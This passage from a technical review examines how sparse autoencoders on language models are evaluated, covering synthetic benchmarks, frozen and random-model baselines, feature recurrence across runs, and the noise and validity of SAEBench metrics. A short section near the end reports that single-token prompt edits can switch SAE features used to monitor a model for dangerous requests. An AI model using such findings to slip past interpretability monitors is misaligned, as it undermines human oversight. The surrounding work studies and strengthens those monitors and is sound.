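$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}}\lvert w_j\cdot d_i\rvert$$

Here L is the dictionary width, N is the number of true directions, and the decoder directions wⱼ and true directions dᵢ all have length 1. The other score, which compares activity, is the F1 of each SAE feature as a detector of the true direction it most resembles, averaged over the features.

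A feature can do well on one score and badly on another. A "mammal" feature with exactly the right direction has a perfect cosine similarity, but its recall is poor if it never fires on pigs. MCC ignores the sign of the cosine, the same choice that produced inert matches in Bal's toy network. The recommended SAE also has only 4,096 features, so it could get a perfect MCC of 1 while missing three quarters of the true directions.

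Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite their poor reconstruction, which agrees with the results on Gemma. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with the true labels on the 4,096 most common directions averaged 0.974. The data were built from straight directions, so SAE probes could fail to beat ordinary probes on a language model even if it had no curved or otherwise nonlinear concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE architectures and training are the bottleneck. Part of the bottleneck is built into the benchmark, though, because training an SAE four times narrower than the true dictionary rewards mixing directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the narrow width by arguing that SAEs on language models are also too narrow.

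The benchmark also showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. A Matching Pursuit SAE, which repeatedly picks the feature that best fits what remains of the activation, had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same directions into fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for this one, while its MCC and F1 fell. When directions overlap more, a flexible encoder has more ways to reconstruct the activation from the wrong features.

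The ranking of architectures can remain unsettled even when the true features are known. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on this benchmark, Matryoshka came last, with an average best cosine of 0.31 at an L0 of 20, compared with 0.64 for TopK. Their training settings and score both differed from the benchmark's own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also found that dead features are a problem for Matryoshka SAEs at low L0, which may explain some of the gap.

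Synthetic tests may overstate SAE performance for another reason. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, generated activations from 16 directions in eight dimensions and trained SAEs on them before and after stretching the space, by up to 100 times more along some axes than others. The stretching is reversible, so it loses no information. But average recovery, measured as the cosine similarity between matched directions, was 0.84 in the original coordinates and 0.50 in the stretched ones. The opposite stretch lowered it to 0.48. Squared error weights all axes equally, so an SAE does best when the data were generated in the same coordinates used to measure that error. Researchers usually train SAEs on synthetic data in those coordinates, but nobody knows whether a language model represents its variables in coordinates that suit squared error.

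### Freezing half of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues propose three frozen baselines, which are SAEs with one part held at or near random values:

| Baseline | Stays random | Training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | What each feature adds to the reconstruction | When each feature is active, and how strongly |
| Frozen encoder | The direction each feature responds to | Its activation threshold and what it adds |
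| Soft-frozen decoder | Roughly what each feature adds, since its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more | Everything else |

If a metric shows that an SAE has learned the model's variables, a fully trained SAE should score far higher on it than these baselines do. Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines "match" trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs), single-feature probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL, the test of whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan (0.73 against 0.72).

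The probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the RAVEL score from the soft-frozen one. The table below lists each baseline's scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160. Each number is an average over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Single-feature probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
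| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. The strictly frozen versions reconstruct much less accurately, and their raw RAVEL scores are misleadingly high because a mask that copies nothing, or everything, already scores about 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05.

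In a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAE and all its baselines score between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL. In Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE scores 0.53 and the baselines score between 0.48 and 0.52. The baselines match the trained SAE in these cases mainly because the trained SAE itself hardly passes the test.

Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests also count against the word "match". The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

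It still makes sense to take the best baseline for each metric. If an SAE with random decoder directions reaches 0.69 on single-feature probing, then a score of 0.69 doesn't show that an SAE has learned the right directions, however that baseline scores on other metrics. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size inflates the score, since some of the tens of thousands of features will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

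The right baseline depends on the claim. Labels and probing scores concern when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its interpretable features don't show that features would be interpretable without training. An SAE with a frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison, and the trained SAE clearly outperforms it. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's features had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where guessing scores 0.5, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. For claims about decoder directions, such as claims about their geometry, the SAE with a frozen decoder is the right baseline.

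Even the frozen decoder contains some information about the model. For the scores above, Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations. With directions spread evenly in space instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and the probing score from 0.69 to 0.67.

### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on reconstruction, interpretability and RAVEL, so the argument depends largely on how random that decoder is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary direction has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. They conclude that the SAE can't align with meaningful directions beyond chance, and must instead be combining nearly random ones efficiently.

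That conclusion doesn't follow, because a direction can be useful without being an exact match. Let d be a feature's starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training may move the feature to

$$w = 0.8\,d + 0.6\,u$$

This vector has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its cosine similarity with d is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint. Its cosine similarity with u is 0.6, far above the 0.02 typical of random directions in Gemma, even though the feature initially had no component along u.

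The SAE can do slightly better because it has 73,728 features. The feature whose random starting direction is nearest to u already has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with u, and moving it as far as the constraint allows raises this to about 0.68. Studies of repeated training runs usually count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore still learn a good deal about the model.

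Korznikov and colleagues have a stronger case under tighter constraints. If a feature must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, its cosine with any perpendicular direction can be at most 0.31. Under this constraint, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. A RAVEL mask can combine many features, so small changes to each may be enough for a good score. The result supports the narrower claim that a good RAVEL score doesn't require individual features to point in the right directions.

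Korznikov and colleagues added this baseline after noticing how little decoder directions move early in ordinary training. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training steps and ended at 0.86, but at the 5% point most directions had barely moved from their initial values. If directions stay close to their initial values, two SAEs that share a random seed may agree partly because they started with the same directions.

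### SAEs on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model, whereas a frozen baseline randomises part of the SAE. They replaced the learned weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model wrote a label for each sampled feature and judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature.

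In many settings, the labels scored about as well on random models as on trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Explained variance was also often similar for random and trained models. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE.

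An SAE can find readable features in a network with random weights because the network still receives readable text. Each token has its own embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and the random weights transform it in the same way every time. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and the nonzero entries of z show which are present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sparse sum of the columns of WD with the same z. An SAE can find a feature for the word "the" in these activations, and that label will be accurate, though the network has learned nothing about language.

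In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but fed it a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word no longer had a consistent embedding. The label scores fell to near chance, so the SAE and the labelling method don't produce readable features from just any activations. This supports the explanation that the structure can come from the text instead of from anything the model learned.

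As Heap and colleagues say, the result doesn't imply that features of trained models are artefacts. They also found a difference between trained and random models that the average scores didn't show. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activation over distinct tokens, which is low if one token accounts for most of the activation. This entropy rose in later layers of trained models. It was generally lower in random models, whose features did not become more complex with depth. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since a feature that responds to unrelated tokens also has high entropy. But anyone who claims that training gave a model some abstract concept should at least search for the same feature in a random copy of the model.

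### Matching features across training runs

If an SAE finds variables that are really in the model, training it again should find them again. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to work out which feature in one run corresponds to which in the other. The simplest method takes each feature's nearest neighbour in the second dictionary. This can count one feature as a match for several, as in an invented example with two features per run:

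| | Run 2, feature C | Run 2, feature D |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, feature A | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Run 1, feature B | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour matching counts both A and B as recurring, because both resemble C. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which is A with C and B with D (1.15, compared with 1.00 for A with D and B with C). This pairing still counts A as recurring but gives B a poor match.

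Paulo and Belrose used this method in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately. They called a feature shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and an orphan otherwise. The choice of algorithm mattered little, since matching by nearest neighbours gave nearly the same proportion of shared features. The threshold is far above chance but fairly lenient, because it accepts directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

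Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, compared with the 30% reported for Llama 3 8B. The two SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. With nine such SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added run, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

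The shared fraction depends on how researchers train the SAE. It fell as the dictionary widened and as k rose, and it grew with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs with a penalty on total activation agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2, but with smaller ReLU SAEs. A recurrence rate from one kind of SAE is therefore a poor guide to another. (For a model's most damaging features, massive activations can also distort the result, as Delisle and Tan showed.)

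Shared features tended to activate more often and to have better labels, but some orphans had good labels too. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a label score of 0.87. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to single characters inside longer words. Any single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

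Features that recur across public SAEs can be weaker evidence of structure in the model than they seem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Similar features in SAEs from neighbouring layers may therefore result partly from the shared seed and partly from variables that persist through the model.

### Is there one correct dictionary?

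Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features, which assumes that there is one correct, or canonical, set. Leask and colleagues argued against this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. As Paulo and Belrose summarise the work, a "meta-SAE", which is trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, can break that SAE's features down into more specific ones. For example, if a "French poetry" feature pointed along 0.8 × French + 0.6 × poetry, a meta-SAE might split it into a French part and a poetry part.

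If a meta-SAE can split an SAE's features into smaller parts, that is good evidence that the features aren't the smallest possible units. It is weaker evidence about which units the model uses, because a meta-SAE, like any other SAE, is trained to favor sparse sums. A later layer might use "French poetry" as a single variable even though its direction can be divided.

Paulo and Belrose take their results as further evidence against a universal set of features and recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide the activations. They attribute this to the training loss, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions.

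Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a less pessimistic explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that features that don't recur individually across runs tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do. Suppose one run learns three features in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No feature has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the other run, so one-to-one matching would show no overlap. But both runs have found the same plane, because each set can reconstruct every point in it.

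They also report that stable features carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have weak individual effects and respond mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But if several features share a plane, weak individual effects are partly to be expected, since the others may cover much of what any one feature adds. Ablating the whole group together could still matter.

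The dispute is partly about what should recur. One-to-one matching suits the claim that a particular feature is a variable in the model, while comparing subspaces suits the weaker claim that the model represents something in a particular plane.

Song and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that mechanistic interpretability should prioritise the consistency of SAE features. *SynthSAEBench* takes its MCC score from their work, and the same formula can compare two trained SAEs if the second dictionary replaces the known directions. The score is an average, so two runs whose matched pairs all have a cosine similarity of 0.7 score the same as two runs in which half the pairs are identical and the other half have a similarity of 0.4. Paulo and Belrose found two distinct peaks in their data, one for shared features and one for orphans, so a histogram of the matched similarities is more informative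 than the average.

### More data, more matches

Some failures to recur may come from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

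| Activations | BatchTopK: encoder and decoder agree on a partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

At 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 17% of the BatchTopK features were shared. Stopping training when the loss levelled off would therefore have left a dictionary that was still changing. Even the smallest run had recognisable counterparts for most features (second column), but their directions were not yet close.

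The table tests the effect of varying the amount of data, not the random seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with independent starting weights could give lower shares than those in the table.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from data. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. With a fixed batch size, these can't both be true when the data shrink by a factor of 100. If the runs with less data took fewer steps, undertraining may partly explain the low shares.

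Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features of a smaller run and a full run will eventually agree under four conditions. The runs must share an objective, have representative data, and reach the best solution for that data, and all of the objective's best solutions must contain the same features. If training gets stuck in local optima, as Paulo and Belrose propose, the third condition fails. The fourth fails for the plane with two equally good sets of directions, where no amount of data would make the features agree.

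### Recurring errors and useful one-offs

Features can recur across runs and still be wrong, because the runs share an objective and therefore its biases. In the earlier absorption example, every run could learn the same "pig" feature, pointing halfway between "mammal" and "pig". The copies would have a cosine similarity of 1 with one another but only 0.71 with the true "pig" direction. More seeds would only make the error look better established. Changing the architecture or the L0 is a better check, because it changes some of the biases.

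Recurrence across SAEs doesn't show that a feature came from the model's training either. Two SAEs trained on one of Heap and colleagues' random transformers might well both find a feature for "the". That feature would reflect real structure in the activations, but it wouldn't be evidence of what a trained model learns.

A feature that appears in only one run can still be useful. A researcher could use the Supreme Court feature to find citations, even though it had no close partner in a second run. Its absence from that run would matter only if the researcher claimed that the model has exactly this variable, or that the dictionary is complete. Combining runs can also improve coverage. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled distinct features from several seeds and built SAEs that were more stable, without losing explained variance.

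## What does a fixed evaluation protocol leave untested?

An SAE can do well on standard tests even if another training run would produce mostly different features. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations often scored about as well on SAEBench as SAEs trained on 500 million. But on Gemma, more than half of the features from the smaller runs had no close match in the larger run. None of SAEBench's eight metrics compares two dictionaries, so the scores couldn't measure this difference. A fixed suite lets researchers compare SAEs, but it supports claims only about what it measures, and only where its scores are precise enough.

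### What SAEBench standardises

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new kinds of SAE reported little beyond the sparsity–fidelity curve. They wanted a suite that was diverse, easy to extend, fast, automatic and reproducible, and they organised its metrics around four things an SAE should do well:

| Capability | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | Loss recovered at a given L0 |
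| Have interpretable features | Automated interpretability |
| Detect concepts | k-sparse probing, feature absorption |
| Keep concepts apart | RAVEL, unlearning, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) |

They ran it on more than 200 SAEs, trained on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Testing an SAE takes about 110 minutes on a consumer graphics card, plus roughly two and a half hours of setup that later tests can reuse.

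SAEBench recommends training a new design at several L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside baselines trained in the same way. Many of the scores depend strongly on sparsity, so one SAE might otherwise beat another only because it is denser. SAEBench also doesn't combine its eight scores into one, because they differ in scale and noise and any weighting would be arbitrary. If one SAE reconstructs better and another does better on RAVEL, the choice between them depends on the intended use.

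A shared protocol lets researchers compare a new SAE with hundreds of existing ones without retraining them, and check one another's results. When David Chanin reran the suite on a public Gemma SAE for *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, eight of the nine scores he compared came within 0.012 of the published values.

A suite can also expose side effects that a single metric would hide, but its scores can still be misread. In their post on the release, Karvonen and colleagues report that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which the field adopted for their better sparsity–fidelity curves, had much worse feature absorption than the ReLU SAEs they replaced. After a change to the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all, and Karvonen and colleagues now believe that the earlier ReLU SAEs scored well because many of their features were dead. The suite measured absorption correctly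 by its own definition both times, but the low rate in the first comparison didn't show that the ReLU architecture was less prone to absorption.

The protocol has also changed between versions. The beta version, from December 2024, counted a word as absorbed only if another feature supplied at least 40% of the letter's signal. The published version drops this threshold and counts partial absorption. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so papers should state which one they used.

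### How much do the scores vary by chance?

One of the five requirements is that every metric be deterministic. A fixed random seed meets this requirement by making the score repeatable, but the score still depends on which texts, features and training examples the seed selects.

To measure this dependence, Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times with different seeds. The SAE, from Gemma Scope, has about 65,000 features and covers the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. He tested six evaluations, including sae-probes, a newer version of k-sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. (He also worked on SAEBench itself, so this is partly an audit of his own work.)

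If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so a 95% test has to multiply by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

A smaller gap between two SAEs, each evaluated once, could easily be noise.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
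|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| k-sparse probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| k-sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
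| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

RAVEL's final score varies much less from run to run than its cause score, evidently because runs with higher cause scores have lower isolation scores. A paper that reports the two scores separately needs a far larger gap before claiming a difference in either one.

Repeating the evaluation helps. Chanin's formula for averaging over several seeds gives a threshold of about 2.3s with three runs per SAE and 1.5s with five. The paper's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula and would count too many chance differences as real. Even with the correct threshold, about one of the 21 pairwise comparisons among seven equally good architectures will appear significant at the 95% level by chance.

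### Reading a published gap

Ghosh and colleagues report single-feature probing accuracy for ReLU SAEs with 16,000 features on the same Gemma layer. Accuracy was 0.787 with 25 million training activations and 0.805 with 500 million. The gap of 0.018 is about half the 0.035 threshold, so a reader who used the table above would conclude nothing from it.

But that threshold comes from an SAE four times as wide. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 features, Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.004 instead of 0.009, which gives a threshold of about 0.016, slightly less than the gap. Neither SAE is a close match, because both use JumpReLU while the SAEs in question use ReLU and have an L0 of about 1,300. The gap is therefore borderline, and settling the question would require evaluating these SAEs several times.

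RAVEL scores from the same SAEs show a different problem, because the final score was higher with 5 million activations (0.657) than with 500 million (0.641). The 0.016 gap is larger than the thresholds from both Gemma Scope SAEs (0.004 and about 0.012), so evaluation noise probably doesn't explain it. Taken at face value, the scores imply that using 1% of the data gives a better SAE.

The thresholds cover only the noise from re-evaluating one trained SAE. Retraining the SAE from a different random start changes its features, which can change the score by more than the evaluation seed does. Claims about the amount of data or an architecture are about what usually happens in training, so they need several training runs for each setting.

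### Telling similar SAEs apart

Chanin measured the effect of training seeds with four Matryoshka SAEs that differ in one setting, the number of nested subsets that training samples at each step. This is the kind of small change that researchers often compare. He trained each design from three seeds and scored it at regular snapshots, then divided the variance of each score into three parts:

| Score | Due to design | Due to training seed | Due to snapshot |
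|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one feature | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, final score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| k-sparse probing, one feature | 5% | 71% | 24% |

For single-feature probing, the training seed affected the results about 14 times as much as the design did, and a different design scored best with each seed. Someone who trained each design only once would probably have picked a different best design with another seed.

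Design accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand times. Four are basic statistics: MSE, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the share of features that are alive. The other three are sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL's final score.

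RAVEL's place on this list is doubtful. The 20% level assumes that the noise in each snapshot is independent, but snapshots from one training run share the effects of that run's seed. The ranking of the four designs on RAVEL also differed across the three seeds, with an average correlation of only 0.20, compared with 0.67 for both sae-probes scores and 1.00 for MSE.

Alternatively, the four designs may be about equally good. In that case, a metric that doesn't separate them is working properly, and MSE separates them only because it measures something else. The result still matters to anyone choosing between such designs, because most of the suite can't help them.

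The metrics agreed more when the SAEs differed more. Chanin also compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels each, and the metrics broadly agreed on a ranking. The average correlation between metrics was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar designs.

### The case against TPP and SCR

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true directions are known, and tested whether SAEs that recovered those directions better got higher scores. The test could not include automated interpretability, which needs text, or RAVEL, which needs a language model.

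For k-sparse probing, the rank correlation between score and true quality ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks that the SAEs could be expected to solve. But scores can reach their ceiling while the SAEs still match the true directions imperfectly. With 16 features per probe, nearly all trained SAEs detected a single direction with more than 99% accuracy, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEBench uses at most five features, and its scores on language models are well below 99%, so the ceiling is mainly a concern for easier versions of the test.

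TPP and SCR did much worse. The SAEs were too narrow to represent every direction, so Chanin also ran TPP on directions the SAEs were unlikely to have learned. A good metric should show no correlation for those directions.

| Score | 10 features ablated | 100 ablated | 500 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on directions outside the dictionary | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

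TPP tracked SAE quality more closely on the directions it should have ignored than on the others. SCR looks sound with 10 features ablated, but even then an artificial SAE with perfect features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features ablated, better SAEs tended to score worse.

TPP and SCR also fell during training on Gemma. With 50 or more ablated features, TPP declined in all four of the SAEs that Chanin followed for 1.5 billion tokens. With 10 ablated features, SCR declined in both BatchTopK SAEs. He takes this as a sign of a bad metric, since training should improve an SAE.

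That argument isn't conclusive. Karvonen and colleagues note that absorption increases with training time, so an SAE may get worse at keeping concepts apart while it gets better at reconstruction. A falling SCR score could accurately reflect that decline. But that decline would not explain the perfect SAE's low score, which is the stronger evidence.

The case against TPP also depends on the synthetic data. On three altered versions of the synthetic model, its correlation with true quality was between 0.65 and 0.77, compared with 0.18 on the original. These figures include deliberately broken SAEs and the perfect one, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and each altered version had only five ordinary SAEs. SCR was unstable in the same test, with its correlation among the ordinary SAEs ranging from −0.10 to 0.90.

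Chanin advises against using either metric. That advice seems right for choosing between SAEs, at least until someone finds settings that work across different data. Karvonen and colleagues mostly report results for 20 ablated features, where the failures are milder than at 500.

The advice affects one of the suite's main findings, that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five metrics. Two of the five are SCR and TPP, and Chanin didn't audit a third, absorption, because it diagnoses one specific failure. That leaves RAVEL and k-sparse probing. Matryoshka SAEs also came closest to the true features in *SynthSAEBench*'s results, so their advantage may be real even if SCR and TPP are poor evidence for it.

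The audit's tests during training used one layer of one language model, and the four similar designs trained for only 300 million tokens, perhaps too few to converge. The audit used three seeds, the minimum for dividing up the variance. Good results on synthetic data can't prove that a metric is right about a language model, where nobody knows the true directions.

### Reliable scores for the wrong claim

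One of Chanin's checks shows why reliability isn't enough. He took a trained SAE and shuffled its decoder directions, so that every feature activated as before but added some other feature's direction to the reconstruction. The shuffled SAE is useless for steering or for any claim about geometry.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| k-sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
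| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The first three scores depend only on when features are active, so they didn't change. The most reliable metric in the audit therefore provides no evidence about decoder directions, while the two metrics that Chanin rejects detect the damage at once. (Detecting it isn't much of an achievement, since shuffling also ruins the reconstruction.)

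The choice of concepts leaves other gaps. The supervised metrics need labelled data, so they cover professions, product reviews, languages, news topics, spelling and a few facts about cities and Nobel laureates. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these are a small part of what a language model represents and that the tests examine only a fraction of each SAE's features. With one feature per probe, the 35 probing tasks can involve at most 35 features, or about 0.05% of a dictionary of 65,000, and sae-probes can involve at most 113.

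The concepts tested are also common. In the probing datasets, at least a fifth of the texts belong to the class the probe has to detect. Nothing in the suite tests whether an SAE has a feature for a concept that appears once in ten million tokens, although finding such concepts is a major reason to train a wide dictionary.

The absorption score covers only first letters. Karvonen and colleagues motivate it with pairs such as "pig" and "mammal" or "India" and "Asia", but a good score on first letters doesn't show that an SAE handles those pairs correctly. The earlier disagreement between absorption metrics on capital letters suggests that results may not carry over even to other spelling properties.

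Most metrics in the suite also evaluate features one at a time or as a simple set. RAVEL can copy many features at once, and SCR and TPP ablate groups, but no metric tests whether several features together represent a curved variable such as the day of the week, or whether two features are redundant.

Results from one middle layer may not hold elsewhere in the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were consistently worse at k-sparse probing in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, while results in a later layer were mixed. Advice about dictionary width based on only one of these layers would be wrong for the other.

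Changing the model is harder because some tests don't work on other models. The suite's RAVEL and unlearning tests support only Gemma models, so Ghosh and colleagues left them out for Qwen and Pythia. The unlearning test also requires a model that already knows the subject, and Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the available question sets.

### What a sample of features can miss

Automated interpretability needs no labelled concepts, so it could cover the whole dictionary, but in practice researchers score a random sample of features. SAEBench uses 1,000, and Chanin used 200 to save compute in the comparison with a shuffled decoder.

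Suppose 1% of an SAE's features share a defect, such as labels that are right for English text and wrong for every other language. The probability that a sample of 200 contains none of them is

$$(1-0.01)^{200} \approx 0.13$$

so about one evaluation in eight would miss the defect entirely. Being 95% sure of including at least one such feature takes a sample of about 300. If the defect affects only 0.1% of features, which is still 65 features in a dictionary of 65,000, it takes about 3,000.

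A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some of the 1%, but they might not noticeably change the average. If the defect lowers a feature's score from 0.85 to 0.50, the expected average falls by 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035, well below the smallest reliable gap for this score, 0.016. The defect would have to affect nearly 5% of features to lower the average by 0.016. A histogram of the individual scores would help, as would reading the lowest-scoring examples.

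Random sampling also ignores how much each feature matters. A random sample of 1,000 features from a dictionary of 65,000 has about an 86% chance of missing all ten of the most frequently active features. Someone who plans to use certain features, for example to monitor a model for dangerous requests, should test all of those features instead of relying on an average over others.

### Inputs that someone has altered

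SAEBench uses ordinary text, but an SAE used as a monitor would face users with a reason to fool it. SAEBench doesn't measure robustness to such attempts. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that robustness should be a basic part of SAE evaluation. In most scenarios, they found tiny changes to a prompt that altered which features were active without much effect on the language model's own activations.

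The search allowed only one token to change, on the assumption that such a small edit barely changes the meaning. But a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and then the features ought to change. The comparison with the model's activations helps distinguish these cases. If the activations stay nearly the same while the features change a great deal, the fragility probably comes from the SAE. The paraphrase results for TopK SAEs, where features near the cutoff switched off after harmless rewording, suggest one way this could happen.

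The result matters most for claims about oversight. When a researcher uses a feature to explore a dataset of news articles, nobody is trying to manipulate the feature, so its response to adversarial prompts may be irrelevant.

### Optimising for the suite

The more researchers use a fixed suite to choose designs, the less its scores may reflect the properties they are meant to measure. The simplest reason is that choosing the highest score favors variants whose scores were raised by noise. If a team tries 20 equally good variants and publishes the highest-scoring one, its score will be, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. For single-feature probing, where the standard deviation is 0.009, evaluation noise alone would produce an apparent gain of 0.017, and differences between training runs would add to it.

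A design can also do better on the tested cases without improving the property they are meant to measure. For example, a team could reserve 26 features for first letters, use labelled words to make each one fire on every word that starts with its letter, and train the rest of the SAE as usual. The SAE would get an excellent absorption score, but its "mammal" feature would fail to fire on pigs as often as before. Repeatedly keeping whichever settings improve this score would push a design in the same direction, even if nobody intended it.

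Ghosh and colleagues showed how a training choice can favour one score. They compared SAEs trained on random activations with SAEs trained on activations selected to be as far apart as possible. The second method gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons but less accurate reconstructions. On Gemma, it selected activation vectors that were 19% to 29% longer than average. The features may be easier to describe, but they come from an unrepresentative sample of the model's activity, and someone who looked only at the interpretability score would not know this.

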